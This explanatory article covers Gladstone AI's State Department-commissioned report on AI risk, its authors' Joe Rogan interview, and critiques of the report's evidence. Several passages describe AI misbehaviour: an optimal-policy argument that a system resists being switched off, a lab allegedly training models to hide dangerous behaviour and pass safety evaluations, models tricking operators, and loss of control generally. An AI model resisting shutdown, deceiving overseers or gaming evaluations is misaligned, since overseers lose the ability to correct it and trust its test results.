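# The Gladstone AI founders on The Joe Rogan Experience and their State Department-commissioned report on AI risk

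## Who are the Harris brothers, and why did the State Department commission their report?

In May 2024 the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris talked for nearly two and a half hours on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the most popular podcasts in the United States. They argued that advanced artificial intelligence could serve as a weapon of mass destruction or escape the control of the companies that build it. Two months earlier, in *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) had made the same case at length and urged the US government to license the most powerful AI systems and limit the computing power behind them. The State Department had paid for that report, which partly explains why a warning from their four-person company, Gladstone AI, made national news.

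### From a mentoring start-up to government briefings

According to Coursalytics' *Jeremie Harris*, a course directory's profile, Jeremie Harris earned a bachelor's degree in physics at the University of Ottawa and a master's in biological physics at Toronto, then left a doctorate on the foundations of quantum mechanics to start a company. The company, SharpestMinds, paired people who wanted to work in AI with experienced mentors. Students paid nothing until an employer hired them, according to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris*. He also hosted a podcast for Towards Data Science, an online publication about machine learning. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, is the lead author of the report.

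The brothers' start-up went through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up incubator, when Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, ran it. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* noted in 2024 that the pair cite this background as evidence that they have the industry's interests at heart, even though their recommendations would upend it.

The Harris brothers turned to AI risk because of two language models from OpenAI. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and what it learns is stored in numbers called weights. The brothers told VentureBeat that they first had doubts after GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. They became serious about the risk after GPT-3 came out in 2020, with much the same design but 175 billion weights and much greater abilities.

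They took from GPT-3 the idea of scaling, which is that a model of roughly constant design improves fairly predictably when its developer gives it more weights, text and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, then by six. This gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which was trained on some 300 billion fragments.

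Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that GPT-3 supplied both a "slope" and a "y-intercept". On a graph of ability against compute, the slope is how much ability rises with each increase in compute, and the intercept fixes how high the line already sits. Anyone who has both can extend the line into the future, and the brothers concluded that things "were about to get wild". This was a bold inference in 2020. Scaling predicts a model's error in guessing text well, but nobody had, or has, an equally tidy rule for when lower error lets a model do something like break into a power grid. Still, it was a good bet on the general direction of the field, made two years before ChatGPT.

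They checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other leading labs, left their company, and spent the next twelve months doing technical research and briefing senior defense and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. About a year before ChatGPT came out, they were running courses for US officials on language models and what might go wrong with them. Jeremie has also testified before the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

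Most of this history comes from the brothers themselves. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, provides some outside support, crediting them with preparing the department's leadership for generative AI well before ChatGPT. His praise appears in a press release from Gladstone AI (2024), which is not a neutral source, but he is a named former official vouching for the early briefings.

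The brothers told TIME that the officials they briefed agreed the risks were significant but said some other team or department was responsible for dealing with them.

### The tender

In late 2021 the brothers found an office that considered AI risk its responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to stop the spread of dangerous weapons. Teams there already had a mandate to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with GZERO Media, Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone "happened upon" the team. He and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 the bureau put out a tender for a report that, according to TIME, could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

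The tender, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*, is available on a website that tracks federal awards (HigherGov, 2022). The bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund posted it on 26 October 2022 as an open competition, with a ceiling of $250,000 and one expected award. The fund wanted a comprehensive assessment of the "proliferation and security risks" of advanced AI, particularly during research and development. Bidders also had to address intentional and accidental bad outcomes, "including misalignment".

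The bureau is concerned with the spread of warheads and nerve agents, but in AI what spreads is mostly a file containing the model's weights. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of compute, while copying its weights takes almost none, and whoever holds a copy has the model. A thief can take the weights, or the developer can publish them as an open-weight model (Gladstone's term is "open-access") that anyone may download, run and modify. A user with the weights can also cheaply strip out the developer's safeguards by training the model further on a small set of examples. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source is "generally a wonderful phenomenon" and that the authors looked hard for ways around restricting it. But he worried that publication is irreversible, telling VentureBeat that if somebody later adapts a published model for an attack, "you just take the damage".

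Misalignment was a more surprising word to find in a State Department notice in 2022. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern model by adjusting its weights until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it directly. A system that behaves well in tests may still have learned a different objective that produces the same behavior there. That is a nuisance in a weak system, but Gladstone argues that it could be catastrophic in a very capable one, because almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and without anyone switching the system off.

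Harris and colleagues tie that danger chiefly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains, including making long-term plans that are likely to work in the real world. TIME's working definition, a technology able to do most tasks at or above human level, is less demanding. A system could meet it and still be unable to plan and carry out a long campaign against human opposition. Harris and colleagues are most concerned about frontier labs, meaning organizations that build cutting-edge general-purpose AI and whose research aims at AGI or could plausibly lead to it. Their examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

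The department had asked about both deliberate misuse and accidents before Gladstone won the work, and the finished report divides its subject in nearly the same way, into weaponization and loss of control. Gladstone had been briefing the office beforehand, so the similarity isn't evidence that the office reached this view of AI on its own. Some of the tender's language probably came from those briefings, though no public document shows who suggested what.

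### When the department commissioned the report, and on what terms

Published accounts differ by a month on when the State Department commissioned the report. Gladstone's website, as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022, the month the bureau posted the tender. TIME, citing public records, gives November 2022, as does GZERO Media in the introduction to its interview. The later date probably reflects the close of the competition on 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

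Work on the report seems to have started later still, around January 2023. Harris and colleagues say they developed the plan over thirteen months, which puts the start in late January 2023, counting back from the date on their title page, 26 February 2024. The federal registration entry *Gladstone Ai Usa* (HigherGov) shows that the company received an award on 11 January 2023, which fits that timing, though the entry does not name the award. VentureBeat dates the start to October 2022, but the competition had only just opened then.

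TIME and Jeremie Harris both call the award a contract, but the tender offered a cooperative agreement. US agencies generally use contracts to buy things for their own use, and cooperative agreements to support work of public value in which they stay closely involved. If "contract" was loose usage and the award was a cooperative agreement, the bureau took part in the project as well as funding it. That would be consistent with the workshops that Gladstone says it held with weapons experts from across the government.

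Gladstone delivered the report to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March, when TIME broke the story. TIME counted 247 pages, but Gladstone gave the length as 280 in a press release that June. The $250,000 comes to about $19,000 a month over thirteen months, a modest budget for a document that proposes a new federal agency, a liability regime and an international treaty system.

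### What "commissioned by" means

The report's first page carries a disclaimer describing it as a publication "for review by" the State Department. The disclaimer states that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views "do not reflect the views" of the department or the US government. In *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Egan reported for CNN that a department official had confirmed the commission and stressed that the report does not represent the government's position. In the same story, a White House spokesperson praised President Biden's executive order on AI and called on Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

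"Commissioned by the State Department" therefore means that one office of the department posed a question, ran a competition, paid the winner and received the answer. It does not mean that officials wrote the recommendations, agreed with them or intended to carry them out. A headline that begins "government-commissioned report says" can easily be mistaken for a statement of the government's own view. Agencies routinely put disclaimers like this one on outside work, so it is no sign that the department was embarrassed by the report.

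It is unknown whether the report influenced the decision it was meant to inform. TIME asked the department about adding AI to the bureau's list and got no reply. The same fund continued to spend money on AI. On 1 April 2024, three weeks after Gladstone published, it offered $2 million for a project on protecting AI research, titled *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (HigherGov, 2024). Later that year it offered $4 million for work on AI models that handle molecules, titled *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (U.S. Department of State). The bureau had evidently come to treat AI as part of its field, but the timing alone is not enough to credit Gladstone with that.

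### Gladstone as a business

Sources also differ on when the brothers and Beall founded the company. VentureBeat says 2022, while GZERO Media implies 2021. The company has two legal entities, both headquartered in Alexandria, Virginia, which explains the difference. Gladstone AI USA dates from October 2021. Gladstone.AI, Inc. dates from August 2022, according to its registration entry, *Gladstone.Ai* (HigherGov). If the company began with the older entity, it was at most a few months old when it reached the nonproliferation bureau.

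Gladstone AI sells training courses, consulting and AI-powered software, mainly to the government. It says it takes no money from venture capitalists or donors, and that it was the first company to deliver an application built on GPT-4 to the US Air Force. The Air Force has become its largest federal customer. Sweetspot's contractor directory entry, *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, lists three federal awards to the newer entity, totaling $1,286,000. One Air Force contract, for *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Compass), has no obvious connection with catastrophic risk.

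Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the founders wanted to give the government technical advice independent of big technology companies and ideologically biased groups. The funding model keeps the firm independent of the labs, but it also means that Gladstone's income comes from the officials it warns, which is relevant to how much to trust its research.

Beall had left by the time the report came out. He started Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched on 11 March 2024, the same day as the report, and aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of that year. The group told TIME that it hoped to raise millions of dollars and did not disclose how much backers had committed.

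The Harris brothers stayed and kept giving briefings, though they said this had become harder. Jeremie told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, they could relay safety researchers' concerns to almost any policymaker and be taken seriously. Afterwards, opinion polarized, with large companies lobbying for light regulation and others demanding a complete stop. The brothers said they planned to concentrate on Congress and the executive branch.

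Joe Rogan is a comedian and mixed martial arts commentator who has run his podcast since 2009. His guests range from fighters and other comedians to physicists and politicians. The conversations often run past two hours, and Rogan follows whatever interests him. This gives guests time to explain an idea like scaling from the beginning to people who have never attended a government briefing on it.

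## What did they tell Joe Rogan in May 2024?

The Harris brothers appeared on episode 2156 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, which was released on 25 May and ran two hours and 27 minutes (Rogan, 2024). That was short for the show, since thirteen of the seventeen numbered episodes that month ran past three hours. The episode listing describes Gladstone AI as "dedicated to promoting the responsible development and adoption of AI" and does not mention the State Department or any danger.

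The brothers argued, roughly, that scaling lets companies turn money into more capable AI. They said these systems would be useful as weapons first and might later become hard to control. They thought no lab could slow down on its own, because its competitors would overtake it. They also said the United States leads the world in chips but lets the models trained on them leak. They concluded that government has to set a minimum standard that every lab must meet.

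### Money, weapons and control

Scaling matters to this argument because it lets a company buy better AI on a schedule. If a bigger version of last year's model is reliably better, the company can raise money, buy chips and expect an improvement, which it couldn't do if progress depended mainly on new ideas. The brothers compared the public to a frog in slowly heating water, because people get used to each new model and no single release seems like the moment to react.

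The founders put weaponization before loss of control, which makes sense because weaponization requires less capability from the model. A person with bad intentions supplies the goal and most of the plan, so the model only has to be good at one harmful thing, such as finding flaws in software. For loss of control to be catastrophic, the model would have to pursue a goal of its own over a long period and get around the people trying to stop it.

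The order also helps with a skeptical audience, because a listener who finds runaway machines far-fetched can still accept that criminals and hostile governments will use a powerful tool. But the risks won't necessarily appear in that order. A model could disobey its developers in small ways long before it could help someone build a biological weapon.

The brothers described a model's weights as an artificial brain to explain what a thief would take. The comparison conveys the weights' value but is misleading in one respect. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so the owner may never notice.

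### The coin game and Goodhart's law

Loss of control is harder to explain than theft. The brothers used an experiment with a simple video game to show how an AI system can end up with the wrong goal without any malice toward its makers.

In the game, CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained an AI system to play it by rewarding the system whenever it got the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. The system became very good at this. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran straight past it to the right-hand end.

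During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the researchers couldn't tell from the score which of the two the system had learned. After the change, the system still dodged obstacles and cleared jumps, but it used those skills to pursue a goal nobody had asked for.

The experiment shows misalignment in a toy game, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large language models or that the wrong goal would be dangerous, so it's unclear how far it supports a claim about AGI. Developers can also reduce the problem by varying the training. Moving the coin around during training helps, for example. But developers can vary only what they think of varying, so the brothers' worry still applies in a narrower form.

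Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a related problem. In its popular form, it holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings. At first, higher ratings go with better answers. With enough training, the chatbot may start to flatter users and sound confident, which raises its ratings without improving its answers.

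The system in the coin game learned the wrong lesson from a sound reward. Goodhart's law applies when the reward itself is a flawed stand-in for what the developer wants, and a more capable system is better at finding the flaw. In both cases, the developer sees a high score and can't easily tell what produced it.

### Why a lab can't slow down alone

The brothers told Rogan to think of safety and security as costs that come out of a company's profit margin. A lab that pays for guards, slower releases and months of testing has less to spend on chips than a lab that doesn't.

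A made-up example shows why good intentions may not fix this. Suppose two labs each choose whether to pay for strong safeguards. If both pay, each gets a benefit of 3. If neither pays, each gets 2, because accidents and theft hurt them both. If only one pays, it falls behind and gets 1, while its rival gets 4. Whatever the other lab does, each is better off by 1 if it skips the safeguards. Both therefore skip them and get 2, though both would prefer to pay and get 3 each.

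If a regulator imposes a penalty greater than 1 for skipping, paying becomes the better choice whatever the other lab does, and both labs end up with 3. Under a minimum standard, a lab can be careful without losing ground because it knows its competitors must be careful too. This also explains how the brothers could be on good terms with people inside the labs while asking the government to restrain those labs.

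The dilemma shrinks if a break-in would do a lab enough damage, or if customers will pay extra for a secure product, because the lab then has its own reasons to invest in security. The brothers' case is stronger for harms that fall mostly on outsiders. If a foreign government steals a lab's model weights, for example, the lab bears only part of the damage.

The most obvious objection is that an American standard doesn't bind China. The brothers argued that the United States has the advantage in the hardware needed to train leading models, but loses much of that advantage if a rival can copy the finished models, and they alleged that China was already spying on American labs. On that view, better security also helps the United States compete with China, because money spent guarding the weights protects its lead. But whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down depends on how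 much Chinese labs rely on American models and how much they can do themselves.

### The turmoil at OpenAI

The brothers had a recent example of a lab under strain. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had left the company less than two weeks before the episode came out. They had jointly led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. *AI 64 Feel the Mundane Utility*, a newsletter from that week, called Leike's initial statement, "I resigned", "a terrible sign".

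Leike soon explained himself in public, writing that safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The company had promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. Such a promise is hard to keep when the same chips could serve customers or train the next model.

The brothers also discussed the previous November's board crisis at OpenAI. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission, not to investors. The board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a director, voted to remove him. Nearly all of the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who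 had fired him left the board.

What happened to the board matters more to the brothers' argument than who was right about Altman. The board had the legal power to overrule the company's commercial interests, but when it used that power, the employees and the main investor undid the decision in under a week. The test is imperfect because the directors explained themselves very badly, and a board that described a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. Even so, the episode is decent evidence that a lab's internal checks can fail under pressure, and it supports the case for an outside check.

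### Rogan's questions

Rogan was often more interested in what AI might become than in the risk of someone stealing it. He asked about machines that suffer, new forms of life, universal basic income (regular state payments to everyone) and whether people already live in a simulation. Nine days earlier, he had hosted Rizwan Virk, who wrote *The Simulation Hypothesis*.

The guests partly prompted the question about suffering by telling Rogan about a behavior that they said engineers call "rant mode". When a user asked GPT-4 to repeat the word "company" over and over, the model would eventually stop and produce text about itself and its suffering. The brothers said that at least one leading lab had made reducing such outputs a routine engineering task.

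A language model can complain convincingly about its fate whether or not it feels anything, because it learns from human writing, which is full of characters who do the same. Training the complaints away doesn't settle whether the model suffers, because it would then be silent either way. The anecdote does illustrate that developers can discourage an unwanted behavior without understanding where it came from.

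The brothers kept bringing the conversation back to national security, and their argument didn't depend on Rogan's other questions. A system can help with a cyberattack or pursue the wrong goal without being alive or conscious, just as the character in the coin game didn't have to want anything. Basic income is a question about how to share the gains from AI if the technology stays under control, which they doubted. An official can decide how well a lab should guard its weights without first answering Rogan's questions, though philosophers take several of them seriously.

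### The funder's advice, and a hopeful ending

The brothers said that a funder in the effective altruism movement had told them not to take their concerns to the government. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and the movement's donors had paid for much of the early research on AI risk.

Some people in that community gave this advice because they feared that if officials saw AI as a source of great power, they would race to build it, perhaps with military money and in secret. Others expected clumsy rules that would be hard to undo. The brothers thought governments would get involved anyway, and that it was better for officials to hear about the risks early from people who understood the technology.

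This is one unnamed person's advice as the brothers remembered it, and it can't be taken as the whole movement's view. By 2023, donors with ties to effective altruism were paying for AI policy fellowships in Washington. The story set the brothers apart from a group that many listeners might have distrusted, and it fits Gladstone's claim that it takes no money from donors.

The brothers were fairly careful about how sure they sounded, given how alarming their message was. They said on air that they could be completely wrong, which is sensible to admit about a forecast that rests on extending a trend. Their proposal could still be justified, since a government can reasonably guard against a disaster it thinks unlikely. But the interview didn't settle how certain a government should be before imposing a given level of regulation.

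Toward the end the conversation turned optimistic. The brothers had described the danger largely as a problem of incentives and poor security, both of which people have fixed in other industries, and they weren't asking Rogan's audience to give up on AI. The coin game is less encouraging, because requiring a lab to test its models doesn't give it a way to find out what the models have learned.

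## How sound was the research behind the report?

Gladstone's research consisted mainly of conversations with more than two hundred people over thirteen months. They worked in the American, British and Canadian governments, at cloud computing companies, at AI safety organizations and at the frontier labs, where the team describes its contacts as "formal and informal". At the labs, the team spoke with executives, policy staff, safety researchers and the people who make the models more capable. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team sought out all the main groups with informed opinions, including people skeptical of AI risk.

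The executive summary names these groups but gives no head count for any of them. This is a gap because the report makes claims about what "many" technical staff at the labs believe, and readers can't tell whether that means six people or sixty.

Interviews like these can establish what insiders fear and often what they have seen. In one account in the report, a major lab tried out newly improved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) with no monitoring or controls in place. Someone who was there is a good source for that, but has no special way of knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain against hundreds of earlier forecasts, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any.

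### Did lab staff think safety was an afterthought?

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, an article in TIME, carried one of the most quoted findings in its headline. The article described a handful of individual complaints. One person described what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" at their lab, which they attributed to a desire not to slow down. Another worried that their lab couldn't contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon.

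Another source, who Gladstone said had "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices, believed the lab was gaming its safety evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behavior. A developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model a little further until it passes. According to Gladstone, it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behavior this way than to remove the behavior. Developers can game evaluations like this whether or not the source was right about that lab.

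Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares most of Gladstone's worries, noted that the report's accounts of labs unprepared for loss of control came from just three people. A skeptic could fairly assume these were the three most worried of the two hundred people interviewed. He wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their lab was unprepared, which the anecdotes don't show.

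Gladstone also withheld the names of its sources and their employers, so a lab can't rebut a specific charge and readers can't tell whether two complaints concern the same lab. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's requests for comment.

There were good reasons to keep the sources anonymous. Jeremie Harris said that many of them had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. Sources could also face legal obstacles. CoinGeek reported on OpenAI insiders who complained that AI companies used sweeping contracts to keep former employees quiet. Accepting only named sources would have limited the study mostly to people with nothing to lose, which would probably have biased it more than using anonymous sources did.

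Selection bias is the more serious problem. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. That reputation gives worried people a reason to get in touch that contented people lack. Harris's reply, in effect, is that the team also sought out skeptics. The team also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in the analysis and recommendations. Those experts could judge whether an attack was plausible, but they couldn't correct for which people at the labs had come forward.

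Later events have made the anonymous complaints more believable. Within months of the report, several OpenAI insiders besides Jan Leike voiced similar worries under their own names. CoinGeek quoted William Saunders, who left in February 2024, objecting to a habit of releasing things first and fixing them later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who organized the group, put the chance of AI turning against humanity at 70%. When Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) described an "exodus" of such researchers from the company. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

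People who resign or sign letters are also a selected group, and 1,300 is a minority of these companies' employees. But it is far more than three, and the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone seems to have picked up a view that people inside the labs really held, even if its interviews couldn't measure how widely they held it in early 2024.

Outsiders can judge a lab's safety work in a way that is easier to check than Gladstone's. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes how the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, so anyone who doubts a grade can look at much of the same evidence. They found the industry weakest on existential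 safety, which broadly agrees with Gladstone's sources. The method's weakness is the opposite of Gladstone's, since public documents reveal little about what happens when a deadline is close. Four of the nine companies also ignored the institute's survey, and the institute is no more neutral than Gladstone.

### Where did the 4–20% estimate come from?

Gladstone privately asked some experts at the frontier labs how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Egan reported that their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Harris and colleagues acknowledged in the report that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

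The number of people behind the range came out only later, when one of the Harris brothers wrote on X that they had asked "5-10" people, according to Krietzberg in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. That is at most one in twenty of the people Gladstone spoke to. Harris added that the 20% was "slightly more anomalous", which suggests the typical answer was closer to the bottom of the range.

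He also wrote that the people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers "in every case". This could mean that people who know more about the technology are more worried about it, but with so few respondents it could also be chance. If five people answered and two of them worked on the most advanced systems, those two would give the two highest answers one time in ten by chance.

The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as risks of events "up to and including" human extinction, which sets no minimum severity. The phrase "global and irreversible effects" doesn't set one either. Mowshowitz pointed out that the winner of an election can have effects of that kind, so an AI-driven influence campaign that swung the White House might count. Publishing a powerful model's weights might also count, since nobody can recall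 them. On a very loose reading, the forecast came true in July 2024, when Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was more specific, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Mowshowitz thought a probability near the low end of Gladstone's range was reasonable for 2024 if the question meant harm on that scale. No known AI incident that year came close. People used AI for fraud and fake political robocalls, but the damage was not global or irreversible in any ordinary sense.

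A year without catastrophe doesn't refute the estimate, though. Suppose somebody started 2024 thinking the annual chance of catastrophe was equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The probability of a year without catastrophe is 0.8 under the first estimate and 0.999 under the second. Dividing 0.8 by the sum of the two gives 0.44, so after one such year the person should give the 20% estimate a probability of 44% instead of 50%. It would take ten such years to bring that down to about 10%.

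In a larger survey of machine learning researchers, run in 2022 by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune. That estimate wasn't limited to a single year, but Gladstone's most optimistic respondent gave nearly the same figure for 2024 alone. The people Gladstone asked either were much more worried than the field as a whole or had a much milder event in mind, and probably both.

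The AI Impacts survey also shows how unreliable such estimates are. When researchers were asked specifically about extinction through humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer doubled to 10%, even though that can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. If a change of wording can double the answer among hundreds of researchers, an informal question to ten people can't support a forecast.

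A sounder exercise would have defined the event, asked everyone the same question and published each answer. Some researchers also test their experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who do well. None of this would have been expensive, and a report that proposes to criminalize some conduct in AI development should have done it or left the number out.

### Evidence and citations

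Krietzberg, who reviewed the full report for TheStreet, a financial news site, complained that Harris and colleagues claim to have evidence for loss of control but don't explore it. In one passage, they acknowledge that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI will behave dangerously, and none that it will behave safely. They rely on theoretical arguments, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and say this approach has "significant limitations".

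Jeremie Harris sounded more confident when he spoke to reporters. He told Egan that a "growing body of evidence", including empirical research published at the top AI conferences, suggested that AI systems could become uncontrollable above a certain level of ability. The two statements are compatible, because an experiment on a weak system is indirect evidence about a strong one. But his statement would have given CNN readers a firmer impression than the report justified.

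The executive summary's bibliography has fourteen entries. Eleven are statements by leaders or staff of AI companies, or news stories about them, and one is an academic paper. The other two, numbers 1 and 9, are sections of the same earlier document by Harris, Harris and Beall, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023), which they label "Deliverable 2".

Reference 1 is one of four citations for the claim that AI is creating new categories of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. Reference 9 is the only citation for the claim that thieves could take the most advanced AI systems from their American developers and use them against the United States, so a reader who checks that claim will find only a source by the same three people.

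The self-citation is less serious than it looks. The label suggests that the survey was an earlier installment of the same project, and putting the evidence in one document and the recommendations in another is normal. The survey also wasn't secret, since DailyAI directed readers to its page 33, which gives examples of AI models that exploited loopholes or tricked their operators to reach a goal. Still, citing one's own work adds no independent support, and the executive summary is the part busy officials were most likely to read.

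OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say that they are trying to build AGI and that some of the risks are grave. These statements are good evidence of what the companies intend, but much weaker evidence that AGI is close. Harris and colleagues concede that the labs "may also face incentives to exaggerate their near-term capabilities", since bold forecasts attract investors.

The academic paper is *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues first posted in 2019. In a simple example of its main idea, a system can end up in one of ten situations. In one of them its owners have switched it off, and it can reach the other nine only if it stays on. If its goal is random, each situation is equally likely to suit that goal best, so for nine goals out of ten the system does better by staying on.

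The mathematics is sound, but it describes ideal decision-makers that always choose the best action for their goal. Real models don't always do that, and developers don't choose goals at random but train hard against many of the ones that would make a system resist shutdown. The paper gives a reason to expect the problem in a very capable system whose training has gone wrong. It can't be used to estimate how often training goes wrong, which is most of what skeptics and believers disagree about.

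Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict on the report as a whole. He mostly agreed with its picture of the danger, as he had before reading it, and thought it could do good by presenting the standard arguments to newcomers in an official-looking form that they might take seriously. But he judged that it failed to make a case that would convince a skeptic who already knew the debate. The report often listed eminent people who were worried instead of giving an argument, and a skeptic could respond by naming others who disagreed.

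### "A lot of hype"

The phrase "extinction-level threat" made the headlines. Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official who set up that department's first AI task force, called the talk of human extinction "quite alarmist" in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study*. But he agreed that malicious uses of AI threaten safety and security, said future systems could be enormously powerful, and described both weapons in the wrong hands and loss of control as dangers. Among present threats, he listed disinformation and cyberattacks first. By then he was running the public-sector business of Domino Data Lab, which sells AI software, so he too had a commercial interest in how governments see the technology.

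David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He doubted that AGI was near and thought there was some time to consider what to do. Even so, he liked the plan, particularly the idea of safeguarding the AI supply chain. He wanted more attention to algorithmic bias and deepfakes, among other harms.

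Bader's position is more coherent than it may sound. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can still want labs to protect their models from theft, because a stolen model could help an attacker long before anything like AGI exists. The weak evidence on loss of control therefore weakens the case for some of Gladstone's recommendations much more than others.

Other critics rejected the whole subject. Krietzberg quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House technology adviser, as saying that "there's no science in X risk" (existential risk). Venkatasubramanian was speaking about the general idea in 2023, before the report existed. His remark fairly describes the probability estimates, but it is less fair to experiments in which AI systems learn the wrong goal, as in the coin game, because other researchers can repeat them.

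In Gladstone's defense, it tied the phrase about extinction to the worst case, and people tended to drop that qualification. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, complained on X that TIME had said open-source AI "will cause" an extinction-level event, and he called the claim very silly. Neither TIME nor Gladstone had said that. But anyone who puts the word "extinction" in a government-funded report can expect headlines to emphasize it. Some of Gladstone's own writing was also lurid. In a related document that Egan quoted, Gladstone imagined a user typing a one-line order to crash the North American electric grid and an AI system carrying it out.

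### Who stood to gain?

Gladstone recommended that the government train more officials in AI, which is a service Gladstone itself provides. TIME noted the overlap in a parenthesis, saying that parts of the plan call for heavy investment in teaching officials the technical basics. Education and training is one of four actions in the second of the plan's five parts.

This is a conflict of interest, though a fairly mild one. The brothers were teaching officials about language models a year before ChatGPT, when there was little money in it, and people who teach a subject because they think it is neglected will naturally recommend more teaching. The recommendation is also easy to judge on its merits, since few people in 2024 would have argued that American officials already understood AI well enough.

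Gladstone's larger but less obvious incentive was future business, because a government that regards AI as a matter of national security will buy more briefings, studies and software from firms like it. Mark Beall had also moved on to campaigning for AI safety laws. The authors were advocates as well as researchers, so their choice of which interviews to quote deserves some suspicion. These incentives don't make the findings false, and the labs have far more money at stake in the opposite conclusion.

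### The brothers' claims about themselves

The brothers told Rogan that Gladstone takes no money from donors or venture investors. Its known income fits this, as it comes from federal awards and from selling services. Mowshowitz also wrote that the effective altruism movement neither funded Gladstone nor had links with it. But private companies don't have to publish their accounts, so outsiders can't confirm the brothers' claim. The claim also covers only Gladstone, and Y Combinator, which takes a stake in the start-ups it backs, had invested in their earlier company.

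Gladstone also depends on people at the AI labs continuing to talk to it. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that conversations with "friends at the frontier labs", including OpenAI, had shaped the brothers' views from the start. Those friends belong to a small social world with shared assumptions about where AI is heading. These ties may explain some of the report's confidence about scaling better than any payment could.

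Their claim to be the only organization of this kind depends on how narrowly one defines the category. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the founders had seen nobody else offering the government independent technical advice on AI risk. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had been advising officials on AI since 2019, and the RAND Corporation and MITRE have supplied the government with technical analysis for decades. The Georgetown center started with a large grant from a donor close to effective altruism, so the brothers could argue that it wasn't independent, but RAND and MITRE are harder to exclude. Gladstone may have been the only small company that depended on government work and concentrated on catastrophic AI risk, but that is much less impressive.

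Gladstone similarly claimed on its website, as quoted by beSpacific, that the State Department had commissioned "the first-ever assessment" of proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI. Researchers had been writing about malicious uses of AI for years, so the claim is more plausible if it means the first government-commissioned study to cover weaponization and misalignment together.

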